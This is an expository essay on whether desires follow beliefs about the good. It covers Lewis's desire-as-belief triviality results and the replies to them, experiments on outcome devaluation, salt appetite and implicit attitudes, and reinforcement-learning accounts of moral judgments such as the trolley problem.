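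Lewis had foreseen this reply. In *Desire as belief II* (1999), first published in 1996, he pointed out that if the paired claim can change freely, there is a matching belief for almost any desire. If Ruth desires something to degree 1/2, her belief that a coin will land heads would match. He objected that the matching claim need not be about goodness, and wrote, "It's too easy, and no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory." Hájek and Pettit answer that an easy victory is still a victory, and that a match may not always be easy to find. With only three equally likely cases, as in the right-hand column of the table, every claim has a probability of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so none matches a desire of 1/2 unless Ruth draws finer distinctions.

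Their better answer is that some established theories of ethics already make "good" depend on the speaker. On the subjectivist theory that G. E. Moore discussed, "this is good" means "I approve of this". Ruth's credence that something is good would then be her credence that she approves of it, which would explain why it matches her desires.

But this makes revision hard to understand. At twenty, Ruth said there was nothing wrong with eating bacon, and at thirty-four she says there is. If each remark only reports what she approved of at the time, both are true and she has corrected nothing. Hájek and Pettit discuss the same problem for two people who disagree, and suggest that if people assume their minds work alike, a difference in attitude is a sign that somebody has formed theirs badly, which gives them something to discuss. Ruth could likewise suspect that she had formed her earlier attitude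 badly. That would be a reason to reconsider it, but it wouldn't make her earlier remark false.

Their proposal for "right" handles Ruth's case better. Suppose the right action is the one that maximises expected goodness by the agent's own credences, while goodness is the same for everyone. What is right for Ruth would then change with her credences, as the proposal requires, but she could still have been mistaken at twenty about what is good.

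The proposal also assumes that people know their own state of mind. Jeffrey Sanford Russell and John Hawthorne give a counterexample in *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems* (2015). Suppose you are looking at a painting that is either a Rembrandt, worth 15 to you, or an excellent forgery, worth 5. If it is real, you can tell. If it is a forgery, you can't, and you value it at 10, the average. If you then learn that you value it at 10, you can infer that it is a forgery, and you value it at 5 instead. Learning how much you valued the painting has changed how much you value it. This isn't just a technical problem, because people are often unsure what they value, as Ruth might be about whether she cares more for pigs or for her friend's good opinion.

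### Does learning that something is true change how much you want it?

The conflict between Lewis's thesis and conditionalisation depends on Invariance, and Stefánsson and Bradley argue that Invariance contradicts Jeffrey's own decision theory. Suppose Ruth's father is having an operation, and she values his recovery 10 points above the alternative. In Jeffrey's theory, a claim that is bound to be true, such as "he will recover or he won't", always has a desirability of 0, because it is no news. The desirabilities of recovery and of the alternative, weighted by their probabilities, must therefore average to 0. If his chances are even, recovery is worth 5 and the alternative −5. If his chance of recovery is 90%, they are worth 1 and −9. As Ruth becomes certain that he will recover, the desirability of recovery falls towards 0. Learning A therefore changes V(A), contrary to Invariance.

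This matches how people respond to news. They aren't thrilled to hear what they already knew, and they don't pay to bring about what has already happened.

But the contradiction depends on where the scale has its zero. Ruth's preferences would be the same if recovery were always worth 10 and the alternative always 0. On that scale Invariance holds, and her general outlook improves from 5 to 9 to 10 as her father's chances rise. Williams sets up the theory this way, as do Russell and Hawthorne. Stefánsson and Bradley mention letting the value of a truth that is certain vary, but consider it non-standard. In an earlier paper against Invariance, *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, Stefánsson acknowledges that Jeffrey accepted a thesis that implies Invariance. So whether Lewis's proof holds up depends on which of two reasonable scales is used.

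The requirement that credence in goodness match desirability fails on a scale that is odd for a theory of values. Suppose someone in 1850 was 95% sure that abolishing slavery would be good. If the desirability of abolition falls to neutral once it has happened, and credence in its goodness must match, that person has to become less sure that abolition was good because it happened. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that only the numbers change, while the ranking of possible worlds from better to worse stays the same. That is a good reply about desirability, whose zero is conventional, but lowering a credence from 95% means the person has become less sure.

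Their final proposal avoids this by letting the degrees of goodness shift too, so that what counts as "good to degree 5" depends on the person's present desirabilities. "Good" then means something like "an improvement on what I now expect". Desirability on this scale measures how welcome some news would be, and a value usually lasts longer than that. Once abolition is certain, it is no longer an improvement, but an abolitionist doesn't value freedom any less.

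Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, keep both the thesis and Invariance by separating facts from values. They treat each possible world as a pair, all the facts and everything that is good or bad, and multiply the probabilities of the two parts to get the probability of the world. If A is purely factual and Å purely evaluative, the two are independent, as Lewis's argument requires. They stay independent when Ruth learns a plain fact, such as what the canteen served on Monday, or a purely moral truth. Only mixed news like "A or Å" can link them, and Bradley and List argue that it is then unsurprising if learning A changes how much a person wants it.

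But few of Ruth's beliefs about the good are purely evaluative. Whether it is good for the canteen to stop selling bacon depends partly on whether pigs suffer, so learning a fact about pigs should change her mind. Bradley and List think their thesis is least objectionable when it covers only complete factual situations, where every fact about pigs and canteens is settled. With that restriction, their thesis looks much like Broome's, because the desire for anything less than a complete situation has to come from averaging over complete ones.

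Another way to give up Invariance is to adopt causal decision theory, which values actions by what they would bring about rather than by what they are evidence for. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, suggest that this lets an opponent of Hume escape the proof. Williams replies that the causal and evidential theories give the same numbers for a person who is already certain how their actions would affect the world, so the proof still applies to that person. One version of causal decision theory does block the proof, but Williams thinks there are independent reasons to reject it. The example of Ann and Bob is also as much of a problem for the causal form of Lewis's thesis as for the original.

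### Later results against the thesis

Russell and Hawthorne found a shorter route to Lewis's conclusion. They show that the thesis makes Å independent of "A or B", whatever B is. Suppose B is Å. Å entails "A or Å", so the two can be independent only if "A or Å" was already certain. The fourth case in Ruth's table must then have had a probability of 0 from the start. Ruth would have to be sure that the canteen will stop selling bacon if stopping isn't good.

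They then attack a more modest principle, that someone who learns that A is better than B should desire A more than B. Suppose you know that you will receive a million dollars and have a pleasant lunch. Neither is news any longer, so both have the same desirability as any other certain truth. If you learn that the million is better than the lunch, the principle requires you to desire it more, but you can't, because both are still certain. So the principle implies, absurdly, that you can't get both if one is better.

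The argument works with either choice of zero, because two certain truths are equally desirable in Jeffrey's theory wherever zero lies. But people can easily judge that the million was the better of two things they already have, probably by imagining life without each one. I think the example casts more doubt on using Jeffrey's desirability to measure what people value than on beliefs about what is better.

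Russell and Hawthorne see only one promising way to keep such principles as they stand, which is to accept that the order in which a person takes in information can matter. "A is better than B" would then test the person's current state of mind. Suppose three outcomes worth 5, 10 and 15 are equally likely, A is true only in the middle one, and B is true in the other two. A and B are both worth 10 on average, so the test fails. If you then learn that the outcome worth 15 won't happen, B is worth only 5 and the test succeeds. You now accept "A is better" after rejecting it, but you were not mistaken before. This account fits some changes of preference, but it doesn't fit an abolitionist who says "I was wrong".

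Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that even the view of desire as expected goodness can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. A defender would have to give up one of those conditions. Nissan-Rozen had earlier raised a doubt about this style of argument in *Jeffrey conditionalization, the principal principle, the desire as belief thesis* (2013). According to Lewis's Principal Principle, people should match their credences to the objective chances, for example by being 50% confident that a fair coin will land heads. This principle can also fail when people update on uncertain evidence, so Lewis's reason for rejecting the desire-as-belief thesis would count against his own principle, which few philosophers would give up.

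### Ideal agents and real changes of mind

Lewis's thesis is about what rationality requires, and none of these results concerns what desires are. Stefánsson and Bradley point out that a psychological claim about ordinary people would need no mathematical refutation, because everyday weakness of will would refute it. A Humean can accept a rational requirement linking beliefs and desires. Michael Smith, for instance, allows that rationality may require certain beliefs and desires to go together, while holding that they are separate states.

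Subjectivists could also accept the thesis, by reading Å as "A would satisfy my considered desires". So if Lewis's argument works, no rational person could always want things exactly as much as they expect to be satisfied by them. Lewis meant to refute one kind of opponent of Hume, but his argument would be just as much of a problem for many of Hume's followers.

Gregory's psychological thesis also differs slightly from the one Lewis attacked. For Gregory, a desire is as strong as the reason the person believes they have, whereas Lewis's equation matches it to how *sure* the person is. Ruth can be certain that she has a weak reason to buy mushrooms, and want them only weakly. A version of Lewis's argument might still apply to the strength of reasons, but it would have to address a thesis closer to Broome's. Byrne and Hájek add that an opponent of Hume may say that the refutation applies only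 to hyper-idealised agents, and Ruth, who craved bacon for years after deciding against it, is not one of them.

Broome's formula is the most defensible link between desire and belief to come out of this debate, and he intended it for both sides. An opponent of Hume can say that Ruth's friend changed Ruth's beliefs about how good a world with fewer bacon breakfasts would be, and that her desires followed. A Humean can say that people's desires determine how good a world is, and that the argument changed what Ruth wanted. Decision theorists work out desirabilities from a person's preferences, and Ruth's preferences at twenty-four would be the same either way.

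## Can wants and likings change without new rewards?

Ruth's preferences after her friend's argument fit both accounts, and we can't observe what she would have preferred without the argument. Psychologists can make that comparison for simpler wants, such as a rat's appetite for food pellets or a person's liking for a stranger. Their experiments use two of the tests proposed for Ruth: whether a want changes in response to information alone, and whether it changes back once the information turns out to be false.

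### A lever for spoiled food

In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they gave some rats pellets followed by injections of lithium chloride, which made them ill and gave them an aversion to the pellets. When the lever came back, pressing it produced no pellets, so the rats could not learn from pressing that it led to food they now disliked. The rats with the aversion still pressed less than those without it.

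A purely model-free learner would have kept pressing as before, because nothing bad had ever followed a press. The rats must have known that pressing produced those pellets, and combined this with what they had since learned about them. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation. In *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008) treat it as the decisive test of whether an action is goal-directed, meaning that it changes at once when its outcome loses value.

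A general loss of appetite can't explain such results. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* (Griffiths, Morris and Balleine, 2014) describes a later experiment by Bernard Balleine and Dickinson in which rats learned two actions that earned different foods. The rats then ate as much as they liked of one food. When they could choose between the actions, but neither produced food, they preferred the one that had earned the other food.

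Long training can remove this flexibility. In 1982 Adams reported that rats pressed the lever less after the devaluation if they had made 100 rewarded presses before it, but not if they had made 500. The usual explanation is that, with the longer training, the lever had come to trigger the press directly, as a habit. People seem to act similarly when they take a biscuit at every meeting long after they have stopped liking them.

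Researchers have struggled to produce such habits in people, though. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues knew of only one published study in which longer training had made people less sensitive to devaluation. They reported five failures to get this effect, two of them in attempts to replicate that study. Laboratory training is short compared with years of everyday repetition, so people may well have habits that these experiments could not create. But the failures are a reason not to attribute a behaviour to habit just because a person has repeated it thousands of times.

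Outcome devaluation shows that an action can lose its value without any new punishment for that action. The pellets themselves lost their value through direct experience, by making the rats ill. Another experiment by Balleine, from 1992, suggests how important such experience is. He trained hungry rats to press for food and then fed some of them until they were full. As long as pressing produced nothing, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. They stopped only after pressing produced food again and they had eaten a little of it while full. Apparently they had to learn from eating it that food is worth less to them when they aren't hungry.

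People do not always need the experience. Griffiths and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study in which participants learned from a red cross over a picture that an outcome was no longer valuable. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex fell, much as it does when people have eaten their fill of a food. But as with the contaminated bacon, the participants had only learned that something would no longer get them what they wanted.

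The rat that stops pressing may not believe that the pellets are bad. Shea and colleagues give the example of a chef in a Chinese restaurant who might read "142" on an order slip as an order for Sichuan beef with rice, although no part of the number stands for beef or for rice. A rat's brain could represent the outcome of pressing in a similarly unstructured way, without a concept of a pellet or of something's being bad. Shea and colleagues think there is preliminary evidence that people do use concepts when they choose actions for their outcomes. So the same test result could be evidence of a belief in a person but of something simpler in a rat.

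### Salt that had only ever been disgusting

Rats can come to want something without tasting it again. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted 12 rats with tubes into their mouths. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall, a tube delivered water about three times as salty as the sea. A second lever was followed by sugar water and a third by nothing. The rats soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

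After at least 50 of these pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone, which together produced a strong appetite for salt by the next day. Laboratory rats normally never experience this state. The levers then appeared without any liquid. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, and over 80% of them made the mouth movements that rats make at pleasant tastes. Their interest in the sugar lever and the third lever did not increase. Several days later, when their salt levels had recovered, they began to avoid the salt lever again.

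The simple learning rule can't produce this, because it would have kept the lever's value below zero until the rats had tasted salt and enjoyed it. Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a model that Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) set out in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving later rewards aside, the pull of a cue is

r + log κ

where r is the value learned in the past and κ (kappa) reflects the present state of the body and brain. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −1. While the rat has enough salt, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pull stays at −1. If the need for salt raises log κ to 3, the pull becomes 2 without any new learning.

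The equation leaves out what each lever predicted. If the rats' need had added 3 to every cue, the third lever would have become attractive too. Their brains must have recorded that the salt lever predicted salt, as well as how unpleasant it had been. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and say the rats drew on a memory of the taste.

A reinforcement theorist can explain the finding by letting the reward depend on what the body lacks, as it does when a thirsty person drinks water. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, a paper on the basal ganglia, takes this approach. On this account, the rats' behaviour changed because of an inborn appetite and something they had learned about the lever. Ruth's craving could also grow without her eating any bacon, for example when she had skipped lunch.

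The salt experiment doesn't support the belief account either. The rats had received no evidence that the lever or the salt was better than they had thought. A defender might answer that a salt-deprived rat correctly senses that salt would now do it good. But a belief ought to serve more than one purpose, so a rat that believed salt was now worth having should have been ready to work for it as well as nibble the metal lever. In several earlier experiments, salt-deprived rats failed to use actions they had learned for getting salt until they had tasted it again while deprived. Robinson and Berridge think their own rats succeeded because the lever was a cue that could itself become attractive.

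### Liking by association or by inference

People's likings can change even when nothing good or bad happens to them. In evaluative conditioning, someone comes to like or dislike a thing because it has appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant. *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues, 2023) mentions the "kill-the-messenger" effect, in which people start to dislike whoever brings them bad news.

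Bertram Gawronski and Galen Bodenhausen published an influential associative account of such changes in 2006. On their view, pairing a face with bad news links the two in memory, and the face later brings back the bad feeling whether or not the person thinks the link means anything. The person can then reason about whether to trust the feeling. Jan De Houwer defends a propositional account, on which pairings affect liking only after someone forms a thought about how the two things are related, such as "this man causes trouble". Unlike a link, such a thought can be true or false, so in *Attitudes beyond associations*, De Houwer, Van Dessel and Moran examine whether liking depends on how people think the paired things are related and on whether they think the information is true.

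Psychologists try to separate the accounts by comparing what people say they like with how they react under time pressure. The most common tool is the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and pictures with two keys. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share one with unpleasant words than when the pairs are swapped. Psychologists infer a preference from these speeds and call it an implicit evaluation. It is a quick reaction and may have little to do with what a person values.

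In 2013 Tal Moran and Yoav Bar-Anan taught people about characters that ended an unpleasant noise and others that ended pleasant music. People said they preferred the ones that ended the noise. Their implicit evaluations favoured the ones that ended the music, as if only the sound paired with each character had counted. The associative account predicts this implicit result.

Other experiments favour the propositional account. Kurdi and Banaji (2019), in *Attitude Change via Repeated Evaluative Pairings Versus Evaluative Statements*, summarise their 2017 comparison of showing people pairings with describing the pairings to them. Some participants repeatedly saw members of invented groups alongside pleasant or unpleasant pictures. Others only read which group would be paired with which kind of picture. Reading changed implicit evaluations more than seeing the pairings did, and the result held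 up in six replications. Doing both never worked significantly better than reading alone. Charlesworth, Kurdi and Banaji (2020), in *Children's implicit attitude acquisition*, found that statements changed children's implicit attitudes but repeated pairings did not.

These results are hard to explain with any theory in which automatic likings grow only through repeated experience. Gawronski and Bodenhausen's theory can explain them more easily, because in it, thinking "Laapians are good" could create a link between Laapians and goodness.

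In experiments with 5,317 participants, Kurdi and Banaji (2019) found evidence of both kinds of learning. Four pairings worked as well as 24, which is hard to reconcile with gradual strengthening. The effect of pairings also depended on whether the experimenters described them as revealing what the groups were really like. But what people learned from statements faded quickly, while what they learned from pairings lasted at least 15 minutes. This suggests that the two methods didn't leave people with exactly the same thought.

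The accounts also disagree about whether people have to notice the pairings. A well-known experiment from 2001 seemed to show that they don't. In 2021 Moran and colleagues repeated it with 1,478 people and again found a small effect among those who counted as unaware by the original criterion. They found no effect by any of three other criteria. This weakens the case for unconscious conditioning, but noticing a pairing is very different from judging that something is good.

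### Taking back a first impression

The experiments on pairings mostly create new likings. People also revise existing evaluations, as when they learn that they have misjudged somebody. In Mann and Ferguson's *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?* (2015), participants read about a man who broke into his neighbours' houses, and they formed a negative implicit evaluation of him. They then learned that the houses had been on fire and that he had gone in to save children. Across seven experiments, this news fully reversed their implicit evaluations.

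To check whether the news had worked simply because saving children is admirable, Mann and Ferguson told other participants that the man had once jumped in front of a subway train to rescue a baby, a deed that people in a pilot test had rated as equally positive. The subway rescue produced a much smaller shift and no reversal, according to *Can we undo our first impressions*, a summary from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. News of the fire had a larger effect because it changed the meaning of the break-ins. If people had only added up good and bad associations, both rescues should have had about the same effect.

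Part of the first impression may still remain. In *Reinterpreting Negative Behaviors*, Korkmaz and Ferguson (2022) ran two experiments about people who did harm to save someone. Learning the reason reversed participants' implicit evaluations of those people but did not remove the association with threat. Participants seem to have ended up liking people they still associated with danger.

People find it harder to discard an impression when they learn only that it had no basis. *How effectively can implicit evaluations be updated?* (Mann, Kurdi and Banaji, 2019) cites 2006 experiments by Aiden Gregg and colleagues, in which people quickly formed a preference between two imaginary groups. Further information readily changed the preference they reported, but their implicit preference persisted after they learned that the original information was baseless. The burning houses may have had a different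 effect because the fire gave people a new way to understand the same break-ins, whereas a retraction gives them nothing to replace the old story. On the second of Ruth's tests, quick likings behave like beliefs in some experiments and like the lutefisk aversion in others.

### Do quick reactions need retraining?

Kurdi, Gershman and Banaji (2019), in *Model-free and model-based learning processes*, applied outcome devaluation to people's likings. In the first of three studies, 1,740 participants chose repeatedly between two invented groups, the Laapians and the Niffians. Choosing one group led to a horizontal bar and a gain of five points, and choosing the other led to a vertical bar and a loss of five. Some participants then completed a second stage in which part of this arrangement changed. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between these participants and those who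 completed only the first stage.

| Second stage | Change in stated evaluation | Change in implicit evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| People watched the bars lead to the opposite points, with no groups present | 1.22 | 0.09 |
| People watched the groups lead to the opposite bars, with no points | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| People chose between the groups again and got the opposite points | 1.59 | 0.42 |

In the first row, participants could work out that the other group would now win them points, and their answers showed that many did. Their implicit evaluations barely changed, but implicit evaluations did change when people chose again and experienced the new results themselves. Across all three studies, with 2,354 participants, watching the bars change shifted stated evaluations by 0.87 standard deviations and implicit ones by 0.03. Kurdi and colleagues concluded that people can revise their stated evaluations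 by reasoning, but that implicit evaluations have to be retrained.

Kurdi has since changed his mind. In *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025) suspected that participants had seen the group that brought them points as kind and the other group as nasty. The bars changed when neither group was there, so participants had no reason to think differently about either group's character. The measure of stated evaluations had a related flaw, because participants had to pick the group that would win them points, which they could do while still preferring the other group.

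Melnikoff and Kurdi's first experiment replicated the original result and supported this explanation. They then designed two experiments that discouraged such moral conclusions, and in these, implicit evaluations did respond to what people could work out, on two different measures. There were 2,572 participants in all. These experiments remove what had been the best evidence that quick reactions ignore reasoning. They also show that people readily judge character from a game about points.

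Even so, a quick reaction can reflect earlier reasoning without any reasoning at the time. *The role of causal structure in implicit evaluation* (2022) presents evidence that implicit evaluations take account of what causes what, apparently by drawing on stored values that already include this information. If that is right, Ruth could have reasoned about pigs once, stored the result, and later felt sick at the smell of bacon without thinking about pigs.

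All these participants had their main values before the experiments began. They already approved of saving children and disapproved of breaking into houses, and they learned which of these the man had been doing. Both a defender of the belief account and a Humean can say that the participants' likings followed their beliefs. The experiments show that information can redirect liking quickly, but not that it can give someone a new thing to care about for its own sake.

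### How a means becomes an end

Some ends are inborn, but Rigoli (2026) argues in *On the origin of the reward function* that people acquire others in at least two ways, through conditioning and imitation.

Conditioning can turn a signal for a reward into something an animal seeks for its own sake. John Parkinson and colleagues showed this in rats in 2005. They taught the rats that a visual cue came before sugar, then devalued the sugar by pairing it with illness. The rats still learned to press a lever that produced only the cue. If they had wanted the cue only as a sign of sugar, they should have lost interest in it.

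A related experiment by Robert Rescorla in 1980 suggests that values can become even more independent of the rewards that produced them. Rats learned that a light predicted food, then that a tone predicted the light. When Rescorla devalued the food, the rats stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. Rigoli concludes that the light was partly a means to food, whereas the tone had become attractive in its own right. Nobody has checked whether rats would work to hear such a tone after the food has lost its value.

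This would help a reinforcement theorist explain why someone stays honest when honesty no longer brings any approval. But honesty is much more abstract than a tone. Rigoli suggests that a person who gets approval for attending services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying their parents might work out what these have in common and begin to value respecting tradition. They would then apply that value in situations where nobody had ever rewarded them. Rigoli calls this explanation speculative. It also relies heavily on inference, since the person has to decide which general description fits the things they already value.

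An acquired reward usually stops motivating an animal that keeps encountering it without the original reward. But adults' ethical values tend to last for decades. Rigoli takes this as a hint that people acquire most of their ends early and seldom lose them later. It could also mean that something other than past reward sustains those values, such as a continuing belief that the values are right.

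Imitation might create ends without any reward. Rigoli's best evidence is a 2008 study by Douglas Greer and Jessica Singer-Dudek with children aged three to five. At first, getting a plastic disc for each correct answer did not improve the children's performance. After watching other children receive discs, they did better on a task when correct answers earned them a disc. Nobody had given them anything in exchange for a disc, so Rigoli argues that they had adopted what seemed to be the other children's end.

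Many other studies of imitation don't isolate this effect. In one, people made choices on behalf of a partner who was more or less willing than they were to wait for money, and their own preferences then shifted towards the partner's. But the partner gave feedback on each choice, so approval could have caused the shift. In another, people were more likely to choose a picture after seeing someone else choose it, but they may have assumed that the other person knew which picture earned a reward.

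The children may have supposed something similar. Adults rarely reward good work with useless objects, so a child who sees others receiving discs has some reason to think that discs are worth having. On the belief account, the child would be learning about value from other people's behaviour, much as people learn from a queue that a restaurant is good. Ruth's second test could separate the explanations. An experimenter could tell the children that the others had only pretended to want the discs. If the discs lost their appeal at once, the children had probably treated the others' interest as evidence. If the children kept working for discs, they had probably picked up the want itself.

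Rigoli also considers whether people can acquire an end just by being told to pursue it. So far, no experiment has shown that they can. Someone who follows an instruction may want approval, or may copy what the speaker seems to want.

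## Are moral values learned from reward and punishment?

Parents give children moral instructions every day, usually with praise or scolding, and most children grow up thinking it is wrong to hurt people. In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed that part of this conviction comes from model-free learning, which also explains why a rat keeps pressing a lever out of habit.

### The man on the footbridge

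Cushman's main example is a pair of imaginary cases known as the trolley problem. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and Ruth can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, she can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Most people accept diverting the trolley but think pushing the man is wrong, even though both actions kill one person and save five.

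Psychologists had often explained this as a conflict between reasoning about the number of lives saved and an emotional reaction against pushing. *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (Ayars, 2016) explains why Cushman thought this too crude. Someone who doesn't care about saving lives won't be moved by knowing that five is more than one, so there must be feeling on both sides. Cushman suggested that the two sides differ in what people value, with model-based learning attaching value to outcomes and model-free learning attaching it to the actions themselves.

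Suppose Ruth pushed other children at nursery school, and each push led to tears and a scolding. Each time, the value she attached to pushing someone fell. When she imagines standing on the footbridge, she can work out that pushing the man would mean one death instead of five, which favours pushing him. But the value she has stored for pushing people reflects only how it turned out in the past, so it counts against pushing the man just as it would against pushing a child in a playground. She has no bad history with switches, so in the switch case she decides by the number of lives.

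Few people have pushed anyone off a bridge, so on Cushman's account they must also learn from other people's experience, for example by seeing violence in films. Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds that people may retrain their stored values by imagining an action's consequences. If so, reasoning could slowly change an aversion.

Crockett's account, published the same year as Cushman's, adds a third system, called Pavlovian, which makes people and animals hold back automatically when they expect something bad. They can learn what to expect, but the holding back is fixed, like a reflex. Crockett compares the three systems to experts who each vote for an action. The system that learns from past experience votes against pushing a man, and the Pavlovian system probably votes strongly against it too, because pushing brings to mind screams and a frightened face. Using a switch to open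 a trapdoor under him should provoke less opposition, and people do condemn it less.

The reflex might also explain why people think it worse to use a death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Crockett suggests that people tend to stop following a line of thought when it leads to something horrible, which reduces the weight they give to whatever comes after it. Suppose each life is worth 1 and this "pruning" halves the weight of a death and everything that depends on it. On the side track, the man's death does nothing to save the five, so diverting the trolley is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. With the trapdoor, the five survive only because he dies, so the weight of their rescue is halved too, and the total is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.

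### Recoiling from a toy gun

In 2012 Cushman and colleagues asked people to act out violence that they knew was harmless, such as smacking a baby doll against a table or pointing a fake gun at the experimenter. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, more than when they only watched such actions. If the reaction had come from imagining an injury, watching should have produced just as strong a reaction. An aversion to performing the action itself, which persists even when people know it is harmless, explains the result better.

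Cushman and two colleagues later linked this aversion to moral judgment. People who said they would be more upset by actions such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several. How upset people said they would be to see a footballer break a leg did not predict their judgments. Ayars points out that this is only a correlation. People who take the rule against killing especially seriously might dislike stage stabbings for that reason.

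### Why Sam doesn't condemn cafés

Ayars's first objection to Cushman is that people are averse to many things they don't consider wrong. Someone who has had a car accident may dread driving without thinking it immoral. Ayars also imagines Sam, who is drinking coffee in a café when an armed robber bursts in. Sam may never want to enter a café again, but he won't feel guilty if he does, or look with suspicion at other customers. Even the people who flinched while pointing a toy gun presumably didn't think they were doing wrong.

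A reinforcement theorist could answer that Sam's experience involved the wrong kind of punishment. Nobody blamed him for drinking coffee, whereas people get angry at a child who pushes others. But parents also get angry about table manners. *Moral Learning* (Railton, 2017) reviews evidence that children in many cultures begin to distinguish moral wrongs from broken social rules by the age of three or four. They consider moral wrongs more serious, and think these would still be wrong even if an adult in charge allowed them. Few parents can have deliberately rewarded their children for drawing this distinction.

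Ayars therefore suggests that people judge an action wrong only if they also recognise that it breaks a moral rule. The aversion might still contribute, perhaps by making the rule seem important. Cushman's theory would then be a partial explanation, but it would lose one of its main attractions, which was that it explained moral judgment without rules.

### Similar judgments despite different childhoods

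If people learn to condemn pushing from its past results, those with different experiences of it should judge the footbridge case differently. Ayars's second objection is that there was little evidence that they do. About 90% of people condemn pushing the man, and so do children as young as three. Judgments vary little with culture, religion or education, even though poorer people tend to see more violence. Boys also use and watch more violence than girls, but in a study of 8,778 people, men were slightly more willing than women to sacrifice one person for several.

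These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem, because children exposed to violence aren't necessarily punished for it. A boy who pushes another child and gets the toy has been rewarded for pushing. Ayars also acknowledges that men and women may differ in other relevant ways, and that a small amount of bad experience, which nearly every child has, might be enough to produce the aversion. Other evidence comes from unusual ways of causing harm. Cushman expected people to judge these less harshly, because people have had less chance to learn that such actions turn out badly. But people condemned pushing the man with a long pole as often as pushing him by hand.

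The remaining objection concerns intention. Cushman suggests that people can learn to dislike adopting a certain goal, just as they learn to dislike a movement. Pushing the man means adopting the goal "harm a person", which has usually ended badly, while the goal in the switch case is only to divert a trolley. Ayars replies that anyone who diverts the trolley also knows that it will kill someone. So the comparison is between harming someone on purpose and knowingly harming them as a side effect, and the victim suffers either way. Everyday punishment doesn't obviously teach the difference either. A child who grabs a toy from a shelf, knowing that everything else will fall and break, will probably get a scolding. The objection is weaker against Crockett, whose explanation relies on pruning rather than on how each kind of harm has turned out before.

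### Learning to spare a stranger

Answering the second objection requires experiments that control what people experience. In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) had people learn to avoid painful electric shocks, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger. They analysed 9,792 choices by 36 people. On each trial, a participant chose between two pictures. Each picture usually led to its own coloured zone, but about 30% of the time it led to the other picture's zone. The participant then made a second choice, which led to a shock or no shock. Participants and strangers later received a tenth of the shocks that had accumulated for them.

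The unusual trials distinguish the two kinds of learning. Suppose Ruth picks a picture that normally leads to the blue zone, but by bad luck she lands in the yellow zone and the stranger gets a shock. If she learns only from results, she will avoid that picture next time. If she uses a mental model, she will choose it again, because it is still her best way of staying out of the yellow zone.

Participants used both model-free and model-based learning, but relied more on model-free learning when protecting the stranger. On a scale from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based), they averaged 0.45 when protecting the stranger and 0.55 when protecting themselves. They differed mainly because they abandoned a choice more often after it had hurt the stranger. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that people may automatically avoid whatever has just harmed someone, though they can't completely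 rule out that people put less effort into planning for others.

People who learned in a more model-free way for the stranger also tended to reject harming some people to help others (a correlation of 0.37). That fits Cushman's and Crockett's theories, but the analysis was exploratory and the sample small. Under these theories, model-free learning should also be associated with judging actions by how unpleasant they are to perform, but several signs of it were instead associated with judging actions by how much suffering they cause.

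This experiment doesn't answer Ayars's second objection, because Lockwood and colleagues did not give people different histories and then compare their moral judgments. Their participants learned which pictures led to shocks, but they already wanted to spare the stranger. Another study, in which people chose between money for themselves and shocks for somebody else, also makes the answer less clear. According to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Juggling Morality While We Learn*, a model in which people track the money and the shocks separately fitted the choices better than one in which they store a combined value from past outcomes.

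### When doing the right thing turns out badly

In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) ran four experiments with 2,328 participants. Each person faced 13 realistic dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. One option followed a moral rule, and the other seemed likely to do more good overall. After choosing, participants read what happened. For a randomly chosen half, weighing costs and benefits always turned out well and following the rule always turned out badly. For the others, it was the reverse.

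In the first experiment, the share choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 52% to 68% when it turned out well, and fell from 56% to 44% when it turned out badly. The first group also ended up agreeing more with general statements in favour of harming some people to help others, by 0.56 standard deviations. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between a charity promoting trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development and a charity supporting conventional medical research. People who had seen cost–benefit reasoning succeed gave the first charity £97.70 on average, while the others gave it £86.73. A larger experiment found no clear difference in donations across all participants, but found one among people who seemed to have learned a general lesson about how to decide. In the last experiment, such people still showed the effects about two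 hours later, in what they thought was an unrelated study.

These results partly answer the second objection, since different histories of outcomes led to different moral choices and convictions. But they don't support Cushman's explanation of the footbridge case. The effect on judgments of particular actions was weaker than the effect on choices, and was not detected in the second experiment. Participants' aversion to pretend harm did not change, but their estimates of how likely each approach was to turn out well did, which suggests model-based learning.

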